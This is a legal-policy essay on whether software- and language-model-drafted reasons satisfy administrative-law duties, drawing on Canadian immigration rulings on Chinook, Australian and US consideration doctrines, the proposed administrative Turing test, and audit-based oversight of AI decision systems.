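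At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason for the decision. She had noticed that the duties in Safarian's CV matched those in his employer's letter almost word for word, so the promised promotion might not have been one. She might have been right, although the letter was ambiguous. Grammond refused to consider the point as support for the decision because the officer had not mentioned it. *Chenery* would have required the same result. Another ruling, reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*, likewise barred the minister's lawyers from supplying reasons that a visa officer had left out.

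Kimia Khosravi had worked as an engineer, taken an MBA and then become a tour guide. She applied to study hotel management so that she could build a resort on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer refused her application in three stock sentences, saying the course was at a lower level than her previous studies, redundant and too expensive. In *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and generated the reasons "by ticking boxes", and so missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he added that if a tool gives an officer a truncated view of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

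A court may uphold a refusal that contains boilerplate. In *Rezvani Gilkolaei v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, Justice Grammond of the Federal Court did so, holding that an officer could answer "boilerplate with boilerplate" where the applicant had said little about her own plans. In *Shaikh*, the same court overturned a refusal where a stock sentence contradicted the evidence and the officer gave no analysis. In both cases, the judge compared the officer's reasons with the applicant's file and did not need to know how the officer had produced those reasons.

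Karas and Asadi conclude from the main rulings that an applicant has to connect the tool to a concrete error, such as a failure to consider important evidence or an unfair process. But the two successful students proved the error from the file without connecting it to the tool, and the judge did not decide what role the tool had played.

### The deleted material in Mehrara

The applicants in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) tried to challenge the tool itself. Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer from Iran, had run a production workshop until the pandemic stopped it. She applied to study management in Canada so she could start again. The officer could not see a "logical progression" in this. Ziaie Moayyed, the lawyer who doubts the department's training on risk flags, represented Mehrara and her son.

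Mehrara had explained in detail why she needed the course, and Justice Michael Battista ruled for them on the ordinary ground that the officer should have explained why she rejected that evidence. They also argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that it had improperly limited her freedom to decide, and that the record was incomplete. The department had not kept the spreadsheet or the officer's working notes. They asked the court to stop presuming that an officer had considered all the evidence when a case was processed with Chinook.

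Battista rejected all of this and called the argument about fettering speculative. He kept the presumption because a challenger can overcome it fairly easily by pointing to important evidence that the reasons don't address. The department had to produce only relevant documents, and relevance depends on the error the applicant alleges. Mehrara's real complaint was a mismatch between her evidence and the reasons, and a judge could see that without the spreadsheet.

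Battista also examined each missing item. Working notes, which a manual for the tool compares to sticky notes, recorded passing thoughts that the final reasons replaced. An officer's thoughts along the way are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", and judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them in every case. Risk indicators could raise concerns about bias, but the department had recorded none for Mehrara, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The spreadsheet contained nothing else that was missing from the main case system.

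He was less comfortable with the department's habit of deleting all this material every day. The result might be different in another case, he wrote, particularly one with risk indicators, and so the deletion "may not reflect best practice". Requiring officials to justify their decisions means little, he reasoned, if nobody can find out roughly how they reach them. He did not, however, order the department to change the practice. The question had already come up in *Ocran*, which IRCC's own *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) describes as a test case on whether records in Chinook cases are complete. There too the court decided the case on the reasons and did not rule on the record. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* recounts that the department had not kept the spreadsheets in that case either.

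Under these rulings, an applicant can obtain material about the tool only if she alleges an error to which it is relevant, but she may need that material to show that the tool caused an error. By the time she asks, the department has deleted it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, makes the same complaint about the burden of proof. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an Administrative Law Matters commentary on *Mehrara*, says an applicant may learn "not much at all" about the software and advises campaigners to try access-to-information requests or new legislation instead. Statutory duties to keep records would be one way to address the problem.

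Still, Battista's reasoning is more defensible than the circularity suggests. Mehrara got her refusal overturned without the spreadsheet, and a court that demanded every incidental note would slow review for everyone. The approach works as long as comparing the reasons with the file reveals the error.

### Rulings on language models

No court appears to have settled how this applies to reasons that a language model drafted for an official. Karas's July 2026 survey names no Canadian immigration ruling on the point. Adé's refusal might have led to one, but the department reopened her file, which usually ends a court challenge before a judge has to address the software. The Federal Court came close in November 2026, when it dealt with the refugee tribunal's phantom citation, but nobody showed that AI was involved.

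The language-model case that Karas does discuss, *Hussein* (2025), concerned a lawyer who relied on court decisions invented by a research tool, without checking them, and kept quiet about the tool through repeated questions from the court. Associate Judge Catharine Moore held that lawyers may use such software but have to disclose it and verify the output, and that this lawyer's conduct justified a costs order. In *Haghshenas*, by contrast, the court treated the use of AI behind a refusal as irrelevant.

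Some of this has a reasonable explanation. A judge can check an officer's claim against the file, but she should not have to search for court decisions that don't exist. The explanation is weaker when a model has summarised a file of several hundred pages, because checking the summary also requires a long search.

Falco (2025), in *Decisions made by AI*, expects applicants to demand the information and inputs that an agency gave to its software, because agencies already have to produce the record behind a decision. Falco concedes that this has failed so far but thinks it will eventually succeed. *Mehrara* helps such applicants more than its outcome suggests, because Battista relied on the finding that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", does not rework or characterise the evidence. A language model that summarises a file does, so an applicant could argue that the summary was part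 of the evidence before the officer and belongs in the record along with the application form.

### A signed ground that nobody held

The harder case for the doctrines involves no invented facts. Suppose an officer spends two minutes on Khosravi's file and decides to refuse because she has a feeling that Khosravi won't go home. She enters the outcome, and a language model writes the reasons. The text mentions the career change and the plan for a resort, then gives two grounds for refusal: an MBA already covers most of what a hotel owner needs, and Khosravi has sent no evidence of financing for construction. Assume all of this fits the file. The officer glances at the text and signs.

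The letter passes every test, even though neither the officer nor anyone else refused the application for the reasons it gives. The grounds are in the decision from the start, so *Chenery* and *Regents* do not exclude them. The agency needs no later statement, so *Ermakov* does not apply. The facts connect to the result well enough for *State Farm*, and the reasons answer the applicant's main points, as *Vavilov* requires. Grammond wrote in *Khosravi* that the officer should have explained, "perhaps in one sentence", why the course was redundant, and the model has supplied that sentence.

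Ready-made reasons carried this risk before language models did. According to Meurrens on Immigration, when officers open Chinook, a message tells them to write an individual note if the generated ones "do not reflect your refusal reasons". The department evidently foresaw that the notes could differ from an officer's reasons. With Chinook, though, repeated wording gave judges a clue. Grammond recognised the sentences because he had read them in other cases. The refusal notes in *Haghshenas*, *Raja* and *Mehrara*, which concerned a lift company, a restaurant and a master's degree, end with nearly the same sentence about leaving Canada, and in two of them it has the same misplaced full stop. A language model can remove that clue by wording every refusal differently.

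The doctrines will still catch some generated reasons, including claims that the file contradicts, such as Adé's robot panels, and grounds that ignore the central evidence or don't support the outcome. They might also catch a ground that looks sincere if other evidence shows that the agency had a different one, as in *Department of Commerce*. But the challengers in that case included states and cities, and they obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Supreme Court requires a strong showing of bad faith before anyone may inquire into what officials were thinking. A student refused a permit has a letter and perhaps some notes. If an official merely accepted a draft without much thought, there may be neither bad faith nor a trail of e-mails to find.

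Rough notes have sometimes provided the same kind of evidence as those e-mails. In *Baker* (1999), which Falco recalls, an immigration officer had written that a woman's case was a "catastrophe" and that Canada could no longer afford such generosity. Canada's Supreme Court found that the notes gave rise to a reasonable apprehension of bias. If the officer had held the same opinions but asked a language model to write a professional refusal, the notes would probably not have revealed them.

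*Baker* also contains an argument for the other side, because the Court treated a subordinate officer's notes as the reasons of the official who made the decision. The law has therefore long accepted that a decision-maker may rely on reasons someone else drafted. If an official reads a generated ground, checks it against the file and would change her mind if it turned out to be false, she has adopted it as her own, and it would be odd to reject it because she didn't write it. However, her signature alone does not show whether she did this.

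The drafting history could show whether the officer or the model chose the ground for refusal. The officer chose it if she told the model to refuse because the applicant had no financing, but the model chose it if she only asked for a refusal letter. A time-stamped note of her grounds, made before she saw a draft, would be better evidence, though an agency could turn the note into a formality. Under *Mehrara*, a court might treat both the instruction and the note as passing thoughts that the final reasons replace. Or it might follow *Haghshenas* and hold that reasonable reasons are enough, wherever they came from.

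Judges who take that last view treat reasons purely as justification. The view has some appeal, because if the rules and the file fully support a refusal, the applicant arguably should have been refused anyway. But many of these decisions require judgment, and the file would support either answer. Khosravi's officer could have granted the permit on the same evidence. Congress had given such judgments to the Commission, and in *Chenery* the Court would not make one on its behalf. If the model picks the grounds and the officer never weighs them, it is hard to see who has made the judgment.

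Even a reason that nobody held binds the agency in one respect, because the government's lawyers can't switch to another if Khosravi disproves it in court. But she wins only a new decision. Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara each got an order sending the case to a different officer, and none got a permit from the judge. Mehrara began her case in 2023 and received her order in October 2024. An agency that had to research and write each refusal had some incentive to get the first one right. A language model can write the next refusal in seconds, and the applicant then has to start again.

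## The case for requiring a person to do the reasoning

A refusal can satisfy every rule about traceable reasons even if a model chose the grounds and an officer signed it without weighing them. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) explains why someone might still reject it. Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, treats accountability as a narrative in which whoever acted tells the people affected how and why they acted. A generated letter looks like such an account, but no person is giving it. On this view, an agency would often owe an applicant a person who works out the reasons in response to her arguments.

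Pasquale offers two replies to any agency that defends a model as just a faster version of the clerks who have long drafted for judges and officials. First, a clerk has some experience of the world she applies the law to and can imagine what losing will do to an applicant, whereas a model only predicts the next word. Second, the comparison doesn't help the agency where the law requires the decision-maker to consider what the applicant herself submitted, because then even a clerk's summary may not be enough.

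The point about imagination is stronger than the reply about prediction, because current models that produce text by prediction solve problems that require long and careful reasoning. But an officer with two minutes per file has little time for imagination.

### A score first and a rationale afterwards

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) makes a more precise argument, using a hypothetical agency that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of earlier successful claims. The US Social Security Administration already uses software to find claims that name certain grave diseases, so that it can process them faster.

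In their example, a claimant needs 100 points to qualify. Her medical record says "ambulates", which would normally cost her 50 points because people who can walk can often work. But she needs a wheeled walker and manages only 300 feet, so the system deducts 25. This reasoning is easy to follow. But if the system is trained on a huge number of past claims, a deduction of 20 may fit the old decisions better for some claimants and 30 for others, with further exceptions inside each group. Eventually nobody can explain why she scored, say, 96. The agency then has a language model, trained on past written decisions, write an opinion to go with the result.

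Suppose the language model writes that she can do seated work. This may be true, and it might even be a good reason to refuse her, but the agency refused her because of her score, which had settled the outcome before the model wrote the sentence. The scoring system did not assess whether she could do seated work. It only compared the words in her file with the words in old files. The language model then looked for the kind of reasons officials had given in similar refusals. Had she scored 101, it could have written an equally fluent opinion in her favour from the same file.

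If she now proves that she can't sit for more than twenty minutes, she refutes the letter, but her score may stay at 96. Pasquale and Malgieri describe such rationales as "designed to fit the outcome", and would object to them even if the text contained no invented facts or bias. They add that the better a tool defends a judge's first impression, the less likely the judge is to correct that impression while writing.

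The argument about the score would also apply to an official who wrote up a score she did not understand, so it doesn't depend on a defect peculiar to language models. This particular objection would not apply to a model that read the evidence, weighed the possible grounds and only then reached a result, at least if the letter reported those grounds.

Pasquale and Malgieri would let the agency use scores to grant benefits quickly but never to refuse a plausible claim. They have good reason to want speed. Of 1,041,383 people who applied for federal disability insurance in one year, 36 per cent were approved initially and 59 per cent eventually, so more than 200,000 probably waited for money they were due. On this view, an award needs no individual reasons because hardly anyone would contest it. In an earlier draft, they also proposed regular audits and a human decision for anyone who challenges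 the result.

### What it means to consider a submission

Pasquale's other reply to the clerk comparison relies on Australian law. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, to protect an area significant to Aboriginal people. The heritage statute required him to consider an expert's report and the about 400 representations attached to it, and he could not delegate this. Tickner read the report, but for the representations he relied on an adviser who had read them and assured him that the report reflected them adequately. This was less than the summary Pasquale says he relied on. The day before he imposed the ban, most of the documents were in Canberra and he was in or near Sydney.

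In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia upheld a ruling that had quashed a minister's ban, partly because the minister had not considered the representations about it. Chief Justice Michael Black held that considering a document requires "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could sort the representations and summarise some of them, but the minister had to see for himself those that relied on photographs. Justice Susan Kiefel thought that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view of them".

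A minister has also lost a case over this duty, even though he had all the papers in front of him. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The department did not release them. At 7:37 and 7:43 pm, it e-mailed the minister's office some 700 pages of new papers, including draft reasons for cancelling both visas again. He signed the drafts unaltered at 8:18 and 8:25. Each stated that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me".

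In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia found that the minister had had at most 43 minutes to consider two cases, and held that this was too short. The court refused to treat "noted" and "considered" as formulas, because each word should mean that the minister had actually engaged with the matter. A language model can put these words into every paragraph whether or not the official engaged with the matter.

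The two men had unusually good evidence. They had e-mails timed to the minute, some of which the government produced because the chief justice had demanded to know why the men were still in detention. Neither the minister nor his chief of staff testified, which made the court more confident in its inferences. Even so, it stressed that the challenger bears the burden of proof and that judges will not lightly make such a finding. In a later case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a challenge to a decision that had taken a minister about an hour. Timing can show that an official had no chance to think about a decision, but it can't show whether an official who had enough time did so.

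The High Court of Australia's ruling in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), which Pasquale does not discuss, limits this argument. Joseph McQueen, an American who had lost his Australian visa, asked the minister to restore it. The minister received 213 pages of letters and other material, a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. He read only the summary and the draft. The proof of his decision was a photograph of the signed page in a ring binder on someone's lap in a car.

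Two lower courts held that the minister should have read McQueen's representations himself, but the High Court disagreed. Unless a statute requires more, a minister may rely on an accurate summary that fully covers the essential content. If the summary omits a material fact that the minister had to consider, not knowing that fact does not make the decision valid. A minister may also adopt reasons drafted by staff if they "actually represent" why he decided as he did.

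An Australian official who relies on a good generated summary might therefore count as having considered the submissions, although the High Court case concerned a summary written by public servants. The condition on draft reasons is stricter. It would rule out a letter whose grounds a model chose after an officer had refused on a hunch, because those grounds are not why she refused. The applicant would still have to prove that the stated grounds were not her reasons.

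### Leaving a discretion open

British and Australian courts also prohibit officials from fettering their discretion. When the law gives an official a choice, she may follow a policy but must remain willing to depart from it in a proper case. The leading British example is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused it an investment grant because ministry policy excluded items costing less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry had been prepared to listen to arguments for an exception.

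Pasquale, citing the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, suggests that the same rule could apply to an official who relies so heavily on software that she no longer exercises her own discretion. US law has no such doctrine, but if it did, it might cover referees who sign whatever Nevada's drafting tool for unemployment appeals recommends.

Deference is hard to distinguish from agreement. An officer who accepts 99 of 100 drafts may have stopped thinking, or those 99 drafts may have been right. The rule also helps little where the law leaves the official no choice, such as when a benefit depends only on whether someone's income is below a fixed limit.

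### Why American challengers can rarely prove that nobody thought

American law recognises a duty much like the one in *Tickner* but makes a breach very hard to prove. The first *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. The agents' lawyers later questioned the agriculture secretary under oath about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. In 1941 the Court ruled that they should not have been allowed to do so. Nobody may question a judge about her deliberations, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

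In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a Memphis park, the Court accepted that a judge might have to question the officials involved because the transport secretary had approved the route without making formal findings. If an agency did make findings at the time, however, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before its officials can be questioned.

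This exception once gave agencies a sensible incentive, because an official who wanted to avoid testifying had to have findings written at the time of the decision, and somebody had to work them out. Generated findings protect an agency from questions even if no official considered the case. The applicant needs evidence of bad faith before she can question anyone, and she will seldom find it without questioning someone, though the challengers to the census question did.

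Australian litigants have more ways to get evidence of how a decision was made. Tickner's adviser spent about three days in the witness box. In a 2019 judgment about a minister who had allegedly spent no more than 11 minutes on a case, the Federal Court of Australia mentioned three ways to establish the facts: discovery of documents, inferences from the minister's failure to give evidence, and a subpoena to the minister.

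Pasquale looks for support in *State Farm*, where the Supreme Court required an agency to "articulate" a satisfactory explanation, and takes the verb to suggest that thought matters. One verb is weak support, and a model can produce a well-articulated connection between facts and outcome. Pasquale's concession that legislatures would have to create a remedy where courts offer none is more convincing.

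### Replies from people who sign things

Pasquale would let software do the reasoning for some decisions. If a camera films a driver passing a red light, a computer can issue the ticket with a short description, and software can also handle an application for a sport fishing licence. Such decisions must be both simple and low in stakes, and a person must be available to hear an appeal without much delay or travel. Pasquale thinks they are relatively rare. Few kinds of decision may qualify, but agencies make simple decisions in enormous numbers, so the exception could cover a large share of their work. Low stakes alone would not qualify a decision. For example, CK was refused a phone contract worth ten euros a month, but she had nothing like a video to check the refusal against.

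Adam Samaha, another American law professor, defends some rubber-stamping in the article "Rubber Stamps". A review in Jotwell explains the term as one person approving another's work without serious independent thought. In passages that Pasquale quotes, Samaha argues that this can produce good decisions at a tolerable cost, or help people cope with too much work. If a specialist has spent a day on a file, a manager who spends five minutes second-guessing her may only add mistakes. In the article's closing passage, reproduced on the blog Notice & Comment, Samaha writes that the charge of rubber-stamping attaches to "both damaging and respect-worthy conduct". His defence works only if the original work is good, so an agency that uses it for generated drafts has to show that the drafts are good.

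Samaha also considers "thoughtfulness audits" to check whether officials think about what they sign, but doubts that they would work. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and then detect it. Even random checks cost money, and the courts and critics who want audits often lack the power to set them up. Detection looks especially hard because an officer who can tell an auditor why she refused someone last week might only have reread the letter.

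Pasquale has a harder time answering the objection that ministers have always signed what their staff wrote. The Federal Court of Australia has dismissed an appeal that challenged a minister for adopting his department's draft reasons unchanged, and *McQueen* treats the practice as settled law. If a minister may adopt a paragraph written by a junior official, it can't matter much who wrote the paragraph.

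It matters who is accountable for the summary a decision-maker relies on. The High Court of Australia lets ministers rely on summaries because the law treats a department's knowledge and experience as the minister's own. Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, points out that this assumes public servants are expert and impartial, and cites several official reports that found some of them too eager to please. But a public servant who writes a misleading summary can at least lose her job over it, and a court can call her as a witness. If a model writes the summary and nobody checks it, the agency no longer has a person who can answer for it.

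If a human clerk made up plausible grounds for refusing a student and the officer signed without reading them, most of what Pasquale objects to would have happened without any software. But if an officer has checked grounds written by a model against the file and can defend them under questioning, the student doesn't seem to have lost anything.

The argument is mainly about who can be held accountable. It supports requiring a named official who knew the grounds and the central evidence before she decided, was free to decide otherwise and can defend the result. This is less than Pasquale asks for, but much more than requiring a signature. Only the point about empathy depends on what a model is. Someone who faces deportation may reasonably want the decision made by a person who can imagine being deported. The High Court gave this little weight in *McQueen*, where it treated the handwriting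 and emotional tone of the man's plea as details that a summary could leave out.

Having someone important decide personally does not always help the affected person either. If an official had refused McQueen, he could have appealed to a tribunal that would have reconsidered the merits. Because the minister chose to decide himself, McQueen had no such appeal, and Boughey notes that a cynic might suspect this was why he did.

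## The case for generated reasons tested across many decisions

People who would accept generated reasons compare them with the work of the officials applicants actually get. Few applicants get one who knows the evidence, weighs the grounds and can defend the result. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which mostly hears disputes over disability compensation, judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case involved thousands of pages. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by the law professors Daniel Ho and David Marcus, quotes a judge who admitted signing rulings he would once have refused: "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites a 2008 survey in which 65 per cent of US asylum officers lacked the time to decide cases thoroughly.

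Appeals do little to improve decisions in general. They help only the people who bring them, and the official who made the mistake may learn nothing. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had noticed that appeal bodies kept sending back its judges' decisions for much the same reasons, with little effect on how the judges decided.

An agency can test software in ways it can't test officials. It can rerun last year's files through the system. It can also submit the same building application under a German name and then an Arabic one and compare the results, a test that wouldn't work on an official who remembered the first file. Software can also check drafts before they go out. The Social Security Administration's Insight program raises more than 30 kinds of flag, including one for drafts that say a claimant can do a job despite listing limitations that rule it out. The agency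 linked the program to faster decisions and fewer errors, though Ho and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated it rigorously.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models a system that would screen every US food-benefit case before payment, instead of only the riskiest ones. The researchers simulated its warnings by taking recorded errors, dropping some at random and adding false alarms. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often a real model would be right, and the researchers acknowledge that staff may fail to correct an error even after a correct warning.

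Human reasons are also less reliable than critics of software sometimes assume. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model an appeal that earlier researchers had given to human judges. Roughly 10 per cent of the judges reversed the conviction although their own reasoning suggested that they meant to uphold it. The model never made this mistake. But this was a single case, and the judges had only an hour. The result also shows only that the model's reasons matched its outcomes, which could be equally true of a model that invents grounds to fit a result.

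### Managing errors across a caseload

The idea of judging an agency by its whole caseload dates back to at least 1973, when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that benefit agencies use statistics to manage the quality of their decisions. The law professor Jerry Mashaw, who wrote the supporting report, thought appeals gave a "mysteriously selective" picture of an agency's mistakes, while a random sample could separate chance errors from those with a common cause. He also saw a drawback in checking every case, because an agency that corrects each mistake has less reason to ask why mistakes recur. In his book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Mashaw argued that reforms from inside an agency were more promising than rules imposed by outsiders.

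Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, tried to work out what accuracy is worth. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and deciding one cost less than $500. One more percentage point of accuracy would be worth $300 a claim, so it would justify spending 60 per cent more on each decision.

Mashaw then criticised this calculation. An accuracy rate counts every error equally, but refusing someone who is severely disabled does far more harm than misjudging a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back, whose claim could reasonably be granted or refused. He also considered a quota under which every judge would grant about 35 per cent of claims. This would almost eliminate the large differences between judges without necessarily making more decisions correct, and claimants would have to compete for a benefit that the law promises to anyone who qualifies.

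### The administrative Turing test

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue that machines need no special standard of explanation because the existing one for officials is good enough. Their example is a Danish parent who stays at home with a sick child and asks the municipality to compensate her for lost earnings. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious, chronic or long-term", she needs to know which facts and criteria led to that conclusion. She has no right to an account of what happened in the caseworker's brain, and on this view she doesn't need the mathematics inside a model either.

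The existing standard has some force. In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights objected to reasons that were "too summary and general" for a woman to mount a reasoned challenge. A stock refusal could fail that test whether a person or software wrote it. But the comparison with the brain omits that Danish law also requires stated reasons to be truthful. A caseworker who refuses the parent on a hunch and then writes a paragraph about the illness breaks that rule, and we can understand why without knowing how her brain works.

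To keep the software up to the human standard, Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test". They borrow the name from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as thinking if a judge who exchanges written messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. The agency would proceed as follows:

1. It gives a share of its cases, say 10 per cent, to both a caseworker and the software, and each drafts a decision with reasons.
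2. It can put both drafts into a standard format so that their style doesn't reveal who wrote them.
3. Another caseworker, who doesn't know which draft is which, chooses the one that decides the case and explains it to the parent more convincingly, then finalises and signs it.
4. The software learns from the signed decision.

They also suggest assigning cases at random, so that software drafts perhaps 80 per cent of decisions and people draft the rest from scratch. Without new decisions drafted by people, the software would learn either from its own output or only from old decisions, and practice could not adapt when, for instance, doctors begin to recognise a new illness.

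What counts as passing isn't entirely clear. The proposal allows software only if a caseworker can't immediately tell its drafts from a colleague's, but in the procedure she judges which draft is more convincing. A machine draft could be recognisable because it is better.

Suppose the agency tests 1,000 cases and the caseworker picks the machine's draft in about half of them. That would show that the software's reasons convince an experienced caseworker about as well as her colleagues' reasons do. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the reasons are correct. Unless she checks both drafts against the file, she may prefer a well-written one with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date. And if her colleagues write thin boilerplate, matching them doesn't show that the software's reasons are good.

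The test is also easier for the caseworker than her ordinary work, because she sees two drafts instead of one. If one grants compensation and the other refuses it, she knows that the case is difficult or that one draft is wrong. The agency may therefore learn more from how often the drafts disagree than from whether she can guess who wrote them.

Two drafts made from the same incomplete file can also agree and both be wrong. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) examines AI systems that make decisions without the necessary facts. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its materials for teaching new staff when they know enough to decide an unemployment claim. A sensible test would include files with a missing fact, where the right response is to ask for it.

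Grading reasons takes more work than counting outcomes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people compared models' reasoning in 22 cases with the European Court of Human Rights' own assessment. They recorded whether each step was present and scored from one to five how fully the model had dealt with it. The researchers also had three language models grade the answers on a larger scale. An agency could do the same for thousands of decisions, but it would first have to test the graders.

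### When an official adopts the reasons

Even a draft that passes every test might not satisfy the duty to give reasons. Under one reading of that duty in European administrative law, an official must be meaningfully involved. If a language model writes a refusal and the agency sends it without that involvement, the letter looks like a set of reasons but doesn't show which factors produced the decision or how much each one counted, so the applicant and the court can't use it to assess how the agency decided.

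On this reading, how the model works is irrelevant once an official has checked the draft and adopted its reasons, because it explains only why she finished sooner. The reading also favors language models over systems that produce only a score, because she can check every sentence of a draft against the file and the law.

Olsen and colleagues consider human involvement secondary to the quality of the legal explanation. This makes little practical difference, since a caseworker signs every decision in both of their schemes. But as the drafts improve, the caseworker has less reason to look closely before signing.

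### Caputo's dossier and deference to audits

Caputo would have American courts look at the system as well as the individual decision. Agencies would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever they rely on an AI system for rules or individual decisions. It would state what the system does, what data it was trained on and how often it errs, with separate figures for different groups of people. It would also describe attempts to make the system fail, plans to monitor it, and every later change. The agency would have to name an official responsible for each system and disclose whether staff review every output and how often they overrule the system. A challenger could attack gaps in the dossier, such as a known fault the agency had ignored.

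A second rule covers updates. Suppose a disability agency retrains its model and the approval rate stays the same, but the model now relies mainly on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants need to prepare different evidence, although nobody has amended the regulations. Caputo would treat this update as a material change, along with any that markedly shifted approval rates or the results for a particular group. For a material change, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the update in effect changed the rule the agency applies, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule. Minor adjustments would need only an entry in the log.

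The boldest part of Caputo's proposal is "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions is reasonable if the agency keeps its dossier up to date, tests and monitors the system, and has independent auditors verify the work. *Chenery* holds an agency to the grounds it gave, but Caputo doubts that a court learns much from an explanation of an AI output, since the agency may just be telling a plausible story. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail.

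Caputo's case for this is partly about cost. Agencies can reuse an audit across many decisions, so oversight might become cheaper per case as the caseload grows. Caputo concedes that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the models. The proposal also needs auditors whom courts can trust. Caputo suggests units inside agencies, backed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Caputo also suggests a central body for the systems with the greatest impact.

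### An agency that graded itself

The veterans' board shows why the choice of auditor matters. In 2018 it decided 85,288 cases, 62 per cent more than the year before, and reported that 94 per cent of its decisions were accurate. The figure came from a team of the board's own lawyers, who read a random sample of draft decisions and wrote to the judges about any legal errors they found.

The team read a random selection of drafts, so researchers could compare those with the rest. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, did this with data on nearly 600,000 cases. According to SIEPR's summary of the findings, the review made no difference to how often veterans appealed decisions, or to how often the court above the board overturned them or sent them back. Veterans succeeded in three-quarters of their appeals against decisions that the team had judged free of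 error.

Veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions, so that last figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong. A comparison on the same decisions is harder to explain away: the team found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the board used the programme to reassure Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". GAO later found that the board still hadn't fully assessed what caused its common errors.

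None of this involved AI, but it bears on deference to audits. The board's 94 per cent accuracy rate brought it only good publicity and less pressure from Congress. If a high score also made its decisions harder to challenge in court, the board would have even more reason to grade itself leniently. Caputo's scheme therefore needs independent verification. Ho and colleagues also propose that agencies publish decisions with names removed, along with the results of each quality review, so that outsiders can check the accuracy rate.

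### Three thousand wrong refusals

Suppose the auditors are independent and competent, and they find that 97 per cent of an agency's refusals are correct. If the agency refuses 100,000 people, it wrongly refuses 3,000 of them. Suppose also that officials working without the software would have been right 90 per cent of the time and wrongly refused 10,000. On balance, the software spares 7,000 people a wrongful refusal. This is a powerful argument, and anyone who insists on slower human reasoning has to explain why 7,000 more people should be wrongly refused. Still, the 3,000 may include some whom an official would have approved.

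American constitutional law leans towards judging accuracy across many decisions. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure an agency owes someone depends partly on the risk of wrongly depriving them of a benefit. Ho and colleagues read this as a concern with the accuracy of the whole system, but they don't suggest that quality control should replace appeals.

The audit doesn't help a woman among the 3,000 when she appeals. She can't use the 3 per cent error rate to prove that her refusal was wrong, since the other 97,000 people could cite it too. She still has to show what is wrong in her own case, and for that she needs specific reasons and probably the record. The score may even count against her if a busy tribunal assumes that a system with such good results probably got her case right. Caputo's presumption covers the technical side of a decision, so it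 shouldn't decide whether a summary misread her employer's letter. But if a model wrote the summary, the agency could call the misreading a technical matter.

The score can also hide a high error rate among refusals. If an agency correctly approves 80,000 people and refuses 20,000, of whom 3,000 were entitled to approval, it is right in 97 per cent of all its decisions, yet 15 per cent of its refusals are wrong.

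Supporters of testing reply that an audit, unlike an individual appeal, can find everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals in the earlier example and find 30 errors, including 20 in which the software ignored the second page of an employer's letter. The agency can then search for every refusal that involved a two-page letter and decide those cases again. If the sample is representative, about 2,000 people will get a new decision, including many who never suspected a mistake.

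Caputo gives this reply some legal support. Correcting one official's error on appeal changes little elsewhere, whereas ordering an agency to repair a shared system improves every case the system handles. Caputo is more cautious about past decisions. A court could set them all aside, but this might overwhelm the agency and leave people unaffected by the fault without a settled decision. It would often be better to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force, though a court might have to set them aside if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

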